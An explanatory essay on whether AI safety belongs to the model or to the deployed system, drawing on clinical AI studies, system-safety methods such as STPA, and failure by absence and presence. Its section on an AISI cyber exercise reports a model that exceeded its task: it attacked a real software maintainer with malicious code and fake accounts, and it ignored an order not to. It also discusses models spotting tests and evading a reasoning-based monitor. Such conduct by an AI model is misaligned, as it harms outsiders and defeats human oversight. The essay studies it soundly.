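The detector is equally accurate in both groups. But a developer who tested it in a specialist clinic, where illness is common, could honestly report that half its alerts were right. In a general practice that bought it, where illness is less common, more than nine in ten alerts would be wrong. Staff who see mostly false alerts also tend to respond to them less, which is called alarm fatigue.

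In practice, accuracy often changes with the mix of patients. In the late 2010s, hundreds of American hospitals used a model from the software company Epic to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested it on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital. Patients developed sepsis in about 7% of the stays. At the alert threshold the researchers used, the model had a sensitivity of 33% and a specificity of 83%, so it missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis. It flagged 18% of all stays, and patients developed sepsis in only 12% of those.

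By the formula, a detector with 90% sensitivity and specificity would have been right in about 39% of its alerts with sepsis as common as it was in Michigan. The model was right in 12%. Its lower accuracy accounts for that difference, while the rarity of sepsis accounts for part of the false alerts.

Epic had reported much better accuracy. A common measure of accuracy is the probability that a model scores a random patient with the condition higher than a random patient without it, so guessing scores 0.5. On this measure, Epic reported between 0.76 and 0.83, and Michigan found 0.63. The two evaluations defined sepsis differently, so not all of this gap comes from moving the model to a new hospital. But Lyons and colleagues (2023) also found that the model's performance varied across nine hospitals in a single network. Epic released an overhauled version in 2022 and advised hospitals to train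 it on their own patients' data.

### Eye screening in Thai clinics

Google's experience in Thailand shows that a model can stay accurate in a new setting and still cause problems. Diabetes can damage the back of the eye and eventually cause blindness. Nurses in Thai clinics photographed patients' eyes and sent the pictures to specialists, who could take up to ten weeks to reply. Google's model was supposed to give an answer within ten minutes. In earlier tests, its sensitivity and specificity were both above 90%.

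For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed and interviewed nurses at 11 clinics in 2018 and 2019. In the first six months, the system rejected 393 of 1,838 images (21%) as too poor to assess. The strict standard was a safety measure, since a model that assesses a blurred image may miss disease. But most of the clinics had no room they could darken properly, which made it hard to take good photographs.

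The study's rules then required nurses to refer those patients to a specialist, even when the nurse could see nothing wrong in the picture. For some patients this meant a long journey and a day off work, and some nurses discouraged people from taking part. Slow internet connections added to the delays. At one clinic the connection failed for two hours, and the nurses screened only 100 patients that day instead of 200.

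Interviews and observation can reveal such problems but not how much they affected anyone's sight. The system's accuracy held up well. Ruamviboonsuk, Tiwari and colleagues (2022) tested it on 7,651 patients at nine Thai primary care sites. For disease severe enough to threaten sight, it had a sensitivity of 91.4% and a specificity of 95.4%. The specialists who reviewed the images had almost the same specificity but a lower sensitivity, 84.8%. Someone who read only the interviews might give up on a good detector because of the lighting, though this study alone would give the impression that the move to Thailand had gone smoothly.

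### A second opinion in Nairobi

Penda Health, a network of affordable clinics in Nairobi, changed both its AI tool and the way staff used it. Most of its patients see a clinical officer, who has three years of training and a year's internship. In early 2024 Penda introduced AI Consult, which sends visit notes to an OpenAI language model and returns advice. Officers had to press a button to get it, and they used the tool in only about 60% of visits.

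A second version, in January 2025, checked the notes automatically as the officer finished each part. A green tick meant no concerns, and a yellow bell meant there was optional advice. A red pop-up required the officer to acknowledge a serious warning before continuing, but the officer still made every decision.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) studied the new version across 39,849 visits. Penda randomly gave half of its officers access to it. Independent doctors then rated the records of 5,666 visits without knowing which officers had the tool. In the main study period, officers with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis.

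The first month went less well. Penda trained its officers but otherwise did little to promote the tool, and they mostly carried on as before. The software also ran silently for the officers without access, so the researchers could count the warnings those officers would have seen. At the start, 35% to 40% of visits in both groups ended with a red warning unresolved. Penda then recruited respected colleagues as coaches and showed each officer how often they left warnings unresolved compared with their peers. The rate fell to 20% among officers with the tool and stayed at 40% among the others.

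| Reduction in errors with the tool | First month | Main period |
|---|---|---|
| Taking the patient's history | 16.7% | 31.8% |
| Ordering tests | 13.8% | 10.3% |
| Diagnosis | 6.4% | 16.0% |
| Treatment | 4.3% | 12.7% |

Korom and colleagues credit the active rollout for much of this improvement. It probably did help, but Penda also improved the software during the first month. Its staff watched officers at work, found that the tool had become slow under real demand, and rebuilt it to respond in under three seconds on average. They also adjusted the model's instructions, for example to stop it from asking for tests the clinics did not offer. Penda randomly assigned the tool but not the rollout, so the study can't separate the effect of the coaching from that of the software changes. The confidence intervals for the two periods also overlap.

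The early problems may have contributed to an infant's death. During the first month, an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen died after the tool generated several red alerts recommending oxygen and another check of the child's breathing. Red alerts did not yet appear reliably on officers' screens, and nobody knows whether the officer saw them.

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a stricter trial that began in April 2025, four days after the first study ended. The researchers enrolled 9,691 patients at 16 Penda clinics and followed them for 14 days. Treatment failures, which included patients coming back with the same symptoms or needing emergency care, occurred in 2.2% of cases with the tool and 2.0% without it. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were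 lower with the tool (odds ratio 0.77), but the 95% confidence interval (0.55 to 1.08) includes no effect. The researchers designed the trial to detect a halving of failures, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit.

In the 2026 trial, nobody added incentives to use the tool. Experts reviewed the model's advice in 1,000 red alerts and rated 92% of it as safe and appropriate or mostly so, but officers followed it fully in only 19.5% of cases and partly in another 57.3%. Coaching might not have changed the result, because the trial measured how patients fared, while the earlier reductions in error came from doctors' ratings of written records. Even with the active rollout, the first study found no significant difference in how many patients still felt unwell about a week later (3.8% with the tool and 4.3% without). The 2026 trial did find better notes, with more appropriate diagnoses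 and treatment plans.

Such averages can also hide individual cases in which the tool helped a patient. Michigan Public (2026) describes an officer named Njeri, who credits the tool with helping her catch a baby's heart defect that she would have missed "on any other day".

### Chatbots in the hands of the public

Penda's officers are trained to know which symptoms to record and to judge the advice they get back, unlike most people who ask a chatbot about a headache. In *Reliability of LLMs as Medical Assistants for the General Public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested how much this matters. They gave 1,298 people in Britain written medical scenarios and asked what the condition might be and what kind of care to seek. They randomly assigned each person to use one of three chatbots (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or whatever sources they would normally use at home.

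When the researchers gave the scenarios directly to the models, the models identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%, which was no better than the group using their usual sources. They also chose the right level of care in fewer than 44.2% of cases, compared with 56.3% for the models alone. In the conversations, people left out important details, the models gave both good and bad suggestions, and users could not tell the good suggestions from the bad.

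Because participants were randomly assigned, the study is good evidence that these chatbots did not help them more than their usual sources. The larger gap, between 94.9% and 34.5%, is harder to interpret because the models alone received a complete description written by doctors, while the participants had to decide what to type. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) calls this the "preformulation gap". Medical benchmarks usually start after someone has picked out the relevant facts, so a high score is weak evidence of how well a model handles a patient's first description of what is wrong. Better design could narrow the gap, for instance by having the model ask the key questions before it answers. The participants were also acting out scenarios rather than worrying about their own symptoms, and the models date from 2024.

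A study by Cotte and colleagues of a dedicated AI symptom-assessment tool, summarised by Xi (2026) on the website 2 Minute Medicine, had more encouraging results. Patients who used the tool became less uncertain and used health services more appropriately. The study measured how patients' intentions changed after using the tool and what care they then sought, whereas Bean's trial compared chatbots with people's usual sources.

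In a study at a Boston clinic, 98 patients talked to a chatbot up to five days before an appointment while doctors watched the conversations live, according to Hits Radio's *Study says AI chatbots could safely help diagnose patients before GPs*. The chatbot's suggestions included the eventual diagnosis in more than half of cases. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) reports that the doctors never had to stop a conversation on the safety grounds they had set in advance, but they corrected or added something in up to six conversations. Without a comparison group, the study can't show whether patients were better off than with the appointment alone, or how the conversations in which doctors stepped in would have gone if nobody had been watching.

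## Whether safety belongs to the model or to the deployed system

The chatbots in the British trial did badly partly because people left out details the models needed. Missing information is also central to a dispute about whether developers can make a model safe without knowing who will use it and for what.

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, argue that they mostly cannot. The two computer scientists were criticising an assumption that they saw behind much safety work, including companies' attempts to train models to refuse dangerous requests and policymakers' search for an amount of training computation above which a model needs regulating. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

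1. Whether an output causes harm usually depends on facts outside the model, such as who receives it and what comes with it.
2. The model lacks those facts, and an adversary can withhold them.
3. Without them, the model can't separate a harmful request from a harmless one that looks the same, so it has to help with both or refuse both.
4. Developers therefore can't settle safety at the level of the model, and most defences against misuse have to sit somewhere else.

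Narayanan and Kapoor's main example is a phishing email, which tricks its recipient into opening something harmful. It might mention an urgent project deadline and ask the recipient to open an attachment. A real colleague could send the same words. The malicious part is the attachment, and the model has no access to it, so a model that refused to write phishing emails would have to refuse ordinary emails too. They would rather rely on email scanners and lists of known malicious web addresses, which work whether a person or a model wrote the message.

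They find the same pattern elsewhere. Somebody trying to make a biological weapon would mostly ask general questions about biology. A propagandist could ask for accurate news summaries and add the misleading context separately. This would probably be more effective than lying. They cite research in which true but misleading social media posts increased vaccine hesitancy 50 times as much as false ones did.

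### When one answer suits everybody

Narayanan and Kapoor grant a few exceptions to their rule. Sexual images of children are harmful however they are used, so developers should train models to refuse requests for them. Copyrighted text that a model has memorised is another exception. They originally included intimate images made without the subject's consent, until a reader pointed out that a model can't tell whether the subject consented. They now treat these images as an example of the rule, but still think it worthwhile for a model to refuse all requests for nudes, because that gives up far less than refusing all requests for emails.

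That correction changes the argument more than they acknowledge. Suppose that a share *q* of the requests that look alike are malicious. Helping with a malicious one adds harm *H*, beyond what the attacker could have done anyway, and helping with a harmless one brings a benefit *B*. Refusing the whole group is better than helping the whole group if

*qH* > (1 − *q*)*B*.

For ordinary emails, *q* is small and *B* is considerable, so the model should help. For sexual images of children, *B* is zero and the model should refuse. Neither decision depends on what a particular user intends. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that the model can't sort the requests one by one, but a developer can still choose a sensible policy for the requests as a group.

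This matters most when *q* is tiny and *H* is enormous. If one biology question in a million comes from a would-be terrorist, refusing makes sense only if the added harm is about a million times the benefit of an ordinary answer. Narayanan and Kapoor put the added harm low, because the information was already on the internet and the hard parts were getting materials, growing cultures and spreading the result. They wrote in 2024, and their estimate needs revising as models improve. Whether a safeguard belongs in the model therefore depends partly on how capable the model is.

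They also limit their claim mostly to misuse, which makes it much narrower than their essay's title. They think it applies less strongly to accidents and bias, and they still see some use in training models to refuse.

### Safe parts and safe systems

System-safety researchers reach a similar conclusion with an argument that does cover accidents. In the tradition that Nancy Leveson helped to build, safety is an *emergent* property, meaning that it arises from how the parts of a system interact and can't be determined by examining each part alone. At the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, for example, an engineer could have tested the fire alarm and the power cut-off separately and found nothing wrong with either.

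Kroll and colleagues apply this to AI. A model's score on a bias or alignment benchmark measures only one component of the system. They consider such tests necessary but think developers and regulators often treat a good score as proof that the whole system is safe. Adding a filter around the model doesn't solve this problem, because the filter is another component whose interactions someone has to study. Dobbe's doubts about purely technical fixes come from the same tradition.

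Kroll and colleagues write that "Safe components do not imply safe systems". This is well supported if a safe component is one that works as specified, because a component can meet a bad specification. The claim is less obvious if "safe" means well designed for the place where the component will operate. Kroll and colleagues cite the Chernobyl nuclear disaster as an accident in which no single component failed, yet they also report that the Soviet nuclear industry had ignored design flaws in its reactors.

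Their own sources also give some reason to doubt that component tests are always necessary. They cite research on "high-reliability organisations", which sometimes keep a good safety record with unreliable equipment by watching its weaknesses closely. But staff can only compensate for a weakness that they know about and have time to correct. It is reasonable to hope for this with a leaky pump, but much less reasonable with software that takes thousands of actions overnight.

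The dispute is also about blame. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that people like to think of safety as a model property because it makes liability simple. A company would be liable if its model broke a safety guarantee, and not otherwise. Kroll and colleagues worry that organizations will instead blame the people who use the system. For example, a hospital might buy a chatbot that recommends the wrong medicine, then blame the nurse who failed to notice. Saying that safety depends on context doesn't settle who is responsible for that context.

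### What can be done before anyone picks a use

The lawyer Cullen O'Keefe (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replies that some safety measures make sense in the model and others in the system or the setting, and that blanket statements excluding either are unhelpful. Narayanan and Kapoor say something close to this once they have listed their exceptions, so the remaining disagreement is about where to look first.

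Building a safety measure into the model has the practical advantage that the measure travels with the model. A developer that publishes a model's trained parameters can't watch what people do with them or install a filter on every computer that runs them. Refusals trained into the model are at least present in the published version, although users can train them away. The developer of a closed model can also monitor how people use it. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that an analyst who reviews hundreds of queries from one account has far more information than a model that judges each request as it arrives.

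*Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, by McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), safety engineers at the University of York, distinguishes two kinds of safety. Downstream safety is the traditional kind, which assesses a system where people will use it. Assessing a self-driving car, for example, includes considering the road layout, speed limits and weather. Upstream safety concerns features of a general-purpose model that matter across many uses, such as whether it can evade human control or will explain how to make a bomb. One example in the paper is a language model adapted to plan voyages for autonomous ships. Its developer can study the model's general weaknesses before anyone has chosen a ship, but can't assess the voyage plans without knowing the ship and the waters.

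The case for upstream work is stronger for *agents*, meaning AI systems that pursue a task over many steps and use tools such as a web browser. In the phishing argument, the model supplies text to a person who may have bad intentions, but an agent can do harm that no user wanted. If a model tends to deceive people who stand in the way of its task, it may do so whether it is deployed in a bank, a hospital or a software company. The damage would differ between them, but we could meaningfully call the model unsafe before knowing where it would be deployed.

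Agents also have more information about their surroundings, which weakens the premise that the model lacks the relevant facts. A criminal who asks only for the text of an email can hide the attachment, but one who has an agent write the email, build the fake web page and send the message reveals most of the scheme. He could still lie or divide the work among separate sessions, so the premise remains fairly strong for deliberate misuse. It is much weaker for the agent's own conduct, since an agent can often find out whether a person or a computer has anything to do with its task. In both cases, the information only helps if the agent acts on it.

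### An agent that had the facts

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave Mythos 5, a model made by Anthropic, a security exercise in which it had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts nine runs out of 43 in which the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people or organisations. In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer into accepting it. AISI (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

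The setting clearly contributed. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute tests models under deliberately permissive conditions, with open internet access and some safety filters switched off, to find out what they can do. Without the internet connection, the model could not have reached the maintainer. AISI no longer provides internet access by default in its cyber tests. It now holds that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected, which strongly supports Kroll and colleagues' view.

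Missing facts might also explain the model's conduct, because it described the people it was targeting as simulated parts of the exercise. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four earlier cases in which Claude models got into real outside systems during tests. Their instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected to the real internet. Those models had false information about their environment, much as Narayanan and Kapoor would predict.

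*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested that explanation for the AISI incident. During long tasks, an agent works from a summary of its earlier work. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise and that the internet was real. They let the model continue from there in a simulation, and separately asked it whether an attack would be harmful.

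With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered correctly that the attack would harm a real person and fell outside the exercise, but even with all 16 it kept attacking in all 25 runs. Opus 5.5, a later Anthropic model, never attacked in 225 runs with the same set of summaries. So missing facts don't explain what Mythos 5 did, and the fault lay at least partly in the model.

The researchers then added a section telling the model not to attack, and it attacked anyway in three runs out of 25. They find this concerning, reasonably enough. But it also means that a plain prohibition stopped the model in 22 runs, after 16 pieces of information had stopped it in none. The surroundings did have a large effect on this model, provided that they included an order. (With so few runs, the true failure rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 31%.)

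Järviniemi and colleagues also ran eight models through 100 other simulated security exercises and counted how often each tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. Mythos 5 did so in 60% of runs, its successor Mythos 5.1 in 0.3%, and Opus 5.5 in none. The scenarios were the same, so this difference comes from the models. Newer models did not always do better, however. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 never did it, the later GPT-5.6 Sol did it in 7% of runs, and the still newer GPT-6 Astra did it in 32%.

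Results of zero also need careful interpretation. When GPT-5.5 held back, its written reasoning was mostly about practical obstacles, whereas Opus 5.5's was mostly about how an attack would be harmful or outside the task. A model that stops because of practical obstacles may behave worse where there are fewer of them.

The Opus 5.5 results are open to a different doubt. Mythos 5 considered that it might be in an alignment test in only 2% of runs, while Anthropic's more recent models considered this much more often. Järviniemi and colleagues can't tell whether the newer models are better behaved or better at spotting a test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about which explanation is right. Suspecting a test could also make a model look worse than it is. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89%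 of runs that the results it was getting were fabricated, so it might attack less often when it believes the consequences are real.

These doubts complicate the claim that an agent has the same tendencies in every setting. If a model behaves well because the scenario looks like a test, its good behaviour depends on the setting, and developers can't assume it will continue in other settings. To find out what a model is disposed to do, developers need to try it in many settings, including some that it can't distinguish from ordinary work.

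A model's faults can still affect defences placed outside it. In one of the earlier incidents, which also involved Mythos 5, Anthropic's transcript monitor would probably have missed the problem because it relied on the model's written reasoning, where the model described the attack as a legitimate part of the exercise.

### Varying the model and its surroundings separately

The AISI experiments changed the model in some comparisons and the information it had in others. Bousetouane (2026) varied both systematically in *Stop Shipping AI Agents on Faith*. He built healthcare and finance agents on three Llama models and ran each under a weak context and a full one. The weak context had poor instructions, little reference material, loosely described tools and few guardrails. The full context improved all of these and added evidence of governance, such as who owns the agent and who approved it.

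The test consisted of 10,000 turns of conversation in 1,000 sessions. A *defect* is a turn in which the agent failed, for example by doing something unsafe, misusing a tool, making an unsupported claim or reporting an action it had not taken. The defect rates are much higher than readers should expect in normal use because the test included traps designed to make the agent fail.

| Share of turns with a defect | Weak context | Full context |
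|---|---|---|
| Weak model (Llama 3, 8 billion parameters) | 98.44% | 52.13% |
| Middle model (Llama 3.3, 70 billion parameters) | 49.79% | 0.54% |
| Strong model (Llama 4 Maverick) | 48.98% | 0.84% |

The strong model in a weak context and the weak model in the full context each failed about half the time, so neither capability nor context was enough on its own. On ten traps that Bousetouane kept back for a final check, the weak healthcare agent failed despite scoring above 90 out of 100 for context, rule compliance and governance.

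Bousetouane concludes that context had the largest effect, but this holds only when reductions are measured as a proportion of the starting defect rate. Improving the context cut the overall defect rate by 73%, from 65.74% to 17.84%, while replacing the weak model with the strong one cut it by 67%, from 75.28% to 24.91%. In percentage points, changing the model had a slightly larger effect (50.4 against 47.9).

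The choice between relative and absolute reductions also affects how the strong and weak models in the table compare. In relative terms, capable models seem to benefit far more from full context, which removed 98% of the strong model's defects and 47% of the weak model's. In percentage points, the two improved almost equally, by 48.1 and 46.3. The remaining defects probably matter most to someone deciding whether to release an agent, and the strong model has far fewer of them.

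"Context" here also means something different from the implementation context in the first claim. Instructions, tool descriptions and guardrails are parts of the AI system, and the people who write them are designing it. The experiment is good evidence that a model's safety depends on what developers build around it. It provides little evidence about whether the hospital or bank that buys the finished agent matters more than its designers do, because no hospital or bank took part. Since Bousetouane changed everything in the context at once, the results don't show whether the better instructions or the governance records had the larger effect.

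The evidence has other weaknesses. AI models judged which turns were defects, and Bousetouane's company, ProofAgent.ai, makes the testing software. The 10,000 turns came from only three models, none of them near the current frontier, and the middle and strongest models performed almost identically. The broad pattern is believable, but the precise percentages shouldn't be relied on much outside this test.

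### Testing for a particular place

If safety depends on both the model and its surroundings, a test that leaves out the surroundings will miss some of the risk. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by a large group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, calls the resulting problem an "evaluation gap", meaning that a system's performance in pre-release tests does not reliably predict how useful or risky it will be in practice. Models that can distinguish a test from real use widen the gap.

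Holmes, Lacerda and Schwartz (2026), in *Making AI Evaluation Deployment-Relevant Through Context Specification*, propose that organisations describe the setting before choosing tests. They think evaluators who skip this step tend to credit or blame the model for effects of workload or incentives. These evaluators may also rely on measures that look rigorous but drift from what they should represent, as the cost label did in the hospitals' health algorithm.

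*Context specification* starts with the people who will use the system, be responsible for it or be affected by its decisions. An evaluation team asks them what they care about and how they do the work in practice, including any undocumented shortcuts. The team then translates their concerns into things it can observe, and records these in a "Context Brief" along with the constraints, the decisions that depend on the results and any remaining uncertainties. The brief also separates questions the team can answer by testing the model's outputs from those that require watching people use the system.

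Holmes and colleagues illustrate this with a publicly owned rail operator that wants to use AI to rank job applicants for its control rooms. The operator has 1,000 employees, 20 regions and little time to fill safety-critical posts. Its staff might ask whether the tool saves them time or creates more work, and whether it shifts liability onto them. The team would also write down how the tool could affect hiring, for instance that hurried recruiters might just take the names at the top of the list. A benchmark of the ranking model can't detect that problem, because it comes from how recruiters use the ranking, however accurate the ranking is.

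This seems sensible, but the rail operator is an illustration, and Holmes and colleagues offer no trial showing that organisations make better decisions when they write such a brief. The method also depends on people anticipating what could go wrong. Someone writing a brief for the AISI exercise could easily have asked which outsiders an agent with internet access might reach, but seems less likely to have predicted that the model would say an attack was harmful and then carry it out. Upstream testing has to find that sort of behaviour.

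## Failing by absence and failing by presence

*Failure by absence*, the more familiar problem, is harm that occurs because protection was missing or did not act when needed. *Failure by presence* is harm that would not have occurred without a safeguard. Because safeguards can fail in this second way, a list of what could go wrong with an AI system should include them.

### Taking the safety system away

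The test for telling the two apart is whether the same events would still have caused the harm without the safety system. At the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in 2011, the sprinkler head in the office would still have leaked, but without an alarm wired to the power supply, the data centre would have kept running, so this was failure by presence. If a sprinkler valve sticks during a warehouse fire, the warehouse burns down just as it would have without the sprinkler. This is failure by absence, provided that a working sprinkler would have controlled the fire.

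A safety system should count as failing by presence only if the whole event turned out worse than it would have without the system. For example, a sprinkler that puts out a hotel fire soaks the carpets, but without it they would probably have burned along with the rest of the hotel. If the system harms someone whom the original danger did not threaten, an analyst should record that harm separately, because the benefit to other people does not undo it.

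### Faults and intended functions

A malfunction, such as a leaking seal or a stuck valve, can cause either kind of failure. Failure by presence can also happen without any malfunction in the protection, as it did at the laboratory.

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publishes separate standards for carmakers on harm with and without a malfunction. *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (ISO 26262, 2018) addresses hazards that arise when electrical and electronic systems malfunction. It assumes that what the system is meant to do is safe. *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (ISO 21448, 2022) addresses hazards that arise without such faults, such as when sensors cannot make out what is on the road or the driver misunderstands what the car is doing.

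Each standard covers both kinds of failure, as automatic emergency braking illustrates:

| | With a fault (ISO 26262) | Without a fault (ISO 21448) |
|---|---|---|
| Failure by absence | The radar breaks and the car does not brake for a pedestrian | The radar works, but the software fails to recognise a pedestrian in heavy rain |
| Failure by presence | A short circuit applies the brakes on a clear motorway | The software mistakes a steel bridge for an obstacle and brakes |

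The two columns overlap. ISO accepts that a poor specification could also be called a fault, but keeps the standards separate because the remedies differ. For example, replacing the radar will not stop a car from braking for bridges if the problem is in its specification. According to ISO, the newer standard is especially relevant to systems that intervene in emergencies. It covers reasonably foreseeable misuse, as the EU's AI Act does, but excludes airbags and stability control, which already have well-established tests.

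### Costs, weak protection and paperwork

Taking the safety system away also removes drawbacks that people knowingly accept, such as the price of the pipes or an hour lost to a fire drill. Whether these count as harm depends on which losses somebody has decided to include. *Extending and Automating a Systems-Theoretic Hazard Analysis for Requirements Generation and Analysis* (Thomas, 2012) uses the example of automatic train doors. Its list of accidents covers people falling out, being hit by a door or being trapped in an emergency. Doors that stay shut at an ordinary stop are therefore not hazardous, but they would be if the list included inconvenience. Since a critic could make a safety system look more harmful by lengthening the list, and its maker could make it look less harmful by shortening it, it is best to fix the list before looking at any cases.

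Protection that is merely too weak fails by absence. The Epic sepsis model missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis in Michigan, but removing it would not have helped doctors find those patients, unless the model had led them to stop looking for sepsis themselves. If one of its false alerts drew a nurse away from a patient who needed help, however, the model would have failed by presence.

*Safety*, a textbook chapter on software with machine-learned components, describes developers who do safety work only for show. They might fill in a hazard table with only the hazards they have already dealt with. This may protect them from liability, but it barely makes the product safer. An accident that follows would usually have happened without the table too, so the failure is one of absence. The exception is when someone relied on the table. A hospital that skipped its own tests because the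 developer's table looked complete might have been safer without the table.

### An automatic brake on landing and take-off

Engineers want to find both kinds of failure before an accident. Many use *fault tree analysis*, which Bell Laboratories developed in 1961 for the Minuteman missile. The analyst starts from an unwanted event and works back to the component failures that could cause it. Thomas reproduces an early example in which a hot-water tank bursts if its relief valve fails to lift and the heating also fails to shut off. Every entry in this tree is a part that did not act, so the tree leaves out a relief valve that opens as designed and scalds somebody, although an analyst could draw a second tree for that.

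*System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (STPA), a four-step method, covers both harmful action and harmful inaction from the start. Leveson and Thomas (2018) explain it in a handbook whose main example is an airliner's automatic brake. STPA treats safety as a problem of control. A controller can be a person, a computer or an organisation, and accidents happen when controllers do not keep the system within safe limits.

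The analyst first lists the losses to prevent, such as deaths or damage to the aircraft, and then the hazards that could lead to them. One hazard is that the aircraft comes too close to other objects on the ground. This can happen if it slows down too little after landing, or if it slows down during take-off after reaching its decision speed, beyond which there may not be enough runway left to stop.

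The second step is to draw a diagram of who or what controls what, and what information each controller gets back. The flight crew control a brake unit, which controls the wheel brakes. The crew arm the autobrake before landing, and they can brake by hand or switch the unit off. The unit uses readings from sensors for wheel speed and for weight on the wheels to determine whether the aircraft has landed. The unit's internal representation of the situation is its *process model*, and it may be wrong.

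In the third step, the analyst looks for situations in which each command could be unsafe. There are four kinds of *unsafe control action*. The table gives an autobrake example of each, and the right-hand column relates it to absence and presence, which are not the handbook's terms.

| Kind of unsafe control action | Autobrake example | Failure |
|---|---|---|
| Not provided | The armed autobrake does not brake after landing | Absence |
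| Provided | The autobrake brakes during a normal take-off | Presence |
| Too early, too late or in the wrong order | The autobrake starts braking too long after touchdown | Absence, until the braking starts |
| Stopped too soon or applied too long | The autobrake stops before the aircraft has slowed to taxiing speed | Absence, once the braking stops |

The match is imperfect. Braking too early or for too long would be failure by presence. Leveson and Thomas also list braking too weakly after landing under "provided", but this is failure by absence, because without the autobrake the aircraft would slow down even less unless the crew braked by hand.

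Each entry has five parts: the source, the type, the control action, the context and a link to one or more hazards. In the take-off example, the autobrake (source) provides (type) the brake command (control action) during a normal take-off (context), which can slow the aircraft after its decision speed (link to hazard). The context is essential because the command is the same on landing and on take-off, and engineers would never include a command that was unsafe in every context. Reversing the entries produces requirements, in this case that the autobrake must brake after landing when armed and must not brake during a normal take-off.

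The fourth step is to work out how each unsafe action could happen. For example, the wheels may slide over a wet runway without spinning, so the unit does not detect the landing. In another scenario, the aircraft skids and the anti-skid function pulses the brakes. While it does, the wheel-speed signal can briefly read zero, and the unit may then treat the aircraft as stopped and fail to brake. One protective function has interfered with another, although nothing is broken. *RL-STPA* (2026), which adapts the method to AI systems that learn by trial and error, counts writing the safety requirements as a fifth step.

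### What the method can and can't find

Leveson and Thomas call the four kinds of unsafe control action "provably complete". There is plausibly no fifth kind, because a controller either gives a command or doesn't, and a command it gives has a time and perhaps a duration. But this guarantee is weaker than it may seem, because the analyst still has to think of the contexts, and as *Safety* notes, no method of hazard analysis can guarantee finding every hazard.

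Leveson and Thomas also report that in many comparisons, STPA found all the scenarios that older methods found and many more, at lower cost. They developed the method themselves, and finding more scenarios does not necessarily prevent more accidents. Still, a method that requires an entry for "provided" is likely to find failures by presence that a search for broken parts would miss.

Researchers have started to use STPA on AI. Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, applied it to three systems, including a Dutch tool designed to warn doctors of sepsis in premature babies. One unsafe control action they identified is a wrong alarm that affects the doctor's decisions. They found that the tool's place in the STPA diagram depends on the hospital's rules. If doctors must act on a warning, the tool controls the doctor, but if they may ignore it, the warning is only information.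 The same false alarm is therefore more dangerous in a hospital that requires doctors to act on it.

Other researchers have applied STPA to the risk that people lose control of advanced AI. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) includes a requirement that safeguards always match or exceed the model's actual capabilities, which addresses protection that is too weak. A team also needs to consider safeguards that act when they shouldn't. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) lists "providing the control action when unnecessary" among the unsafe actions.

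### When acting and not acting are both dangerous

Sometimes a controller has no safe option. Thomas gives a formal test for this. Write *A*(*c*) if giving a command in context *c* leads to a hazard, and *N*(*c*) if withholding it does. A safe rule for the controller exists only if

there is no context *c* in which *A*(*c*) and *N*(*c*) are both true.

Software can check a list of contexts for such conflicts but can't resolve them. Suppose a fire breaks out on a moving train. If the doors open, passengers may fall out, and if they stay shut, passengers may be trapped. No rule for the door controller solves this, so the designers have to change something else, such as adding a way into the next carriage.

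A controller can face a similar problem when it can't tell two contexts apart. *Introduction to STPA* (Thomas, 2020) considers a pump that lets patients give themselves opioids for pain. The pump's hazards include overdose and underdose. A dose limit protects a patient who is close to an overdose, but prolongs the pain of another who could safely have more. If the pump can't distinguish these patients, it has to treat them alike, so someone has to decide which error matters more. A language model likewise has to treat identical requests from honest and malicious users the same way.

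### When a safety system breaks even

STPA can't make that decision because it is a worst-case method. An unsafe action goes on the list however unlikely it is, and even if another safeguard would probably catch it. This is sensible for finding problems, but deciding whether to install a safety system also requires some idea of how often it will help and how often it will do harm. For one use of the system, such as one car journey,

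net benefit = *p* × *r* × *H* − (1 − *p*) × *q* × *h*,

where

- *p* is the probability that the danger arises,
- *r* is the probability that the system averts it,
- *H* is the harm averted,
- *q* is the probability that the system activates when there is no danger, and
- *h* is the harm that such a false activation does.

The earlier calculation for sprinklers had the same form, with yearly numbers of fires and accidental discharges instead of probabilities.

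Suppose the danger arises in 1 in 10,000 uses, the system averts it nine times in ten (*r* = 0.9), and each success prevents 100 units of harm. The expected benefit is 0.0001 × 0.9 × 100 = 0.009 per use. If the system activates falsely in 1 in 1,000 safe uses and does 5 units of harm each time, the expected harm is about 0.005 per use. On average, the system does more good than harm, even though it activates falsely about 11 times for every time it averts the danger.

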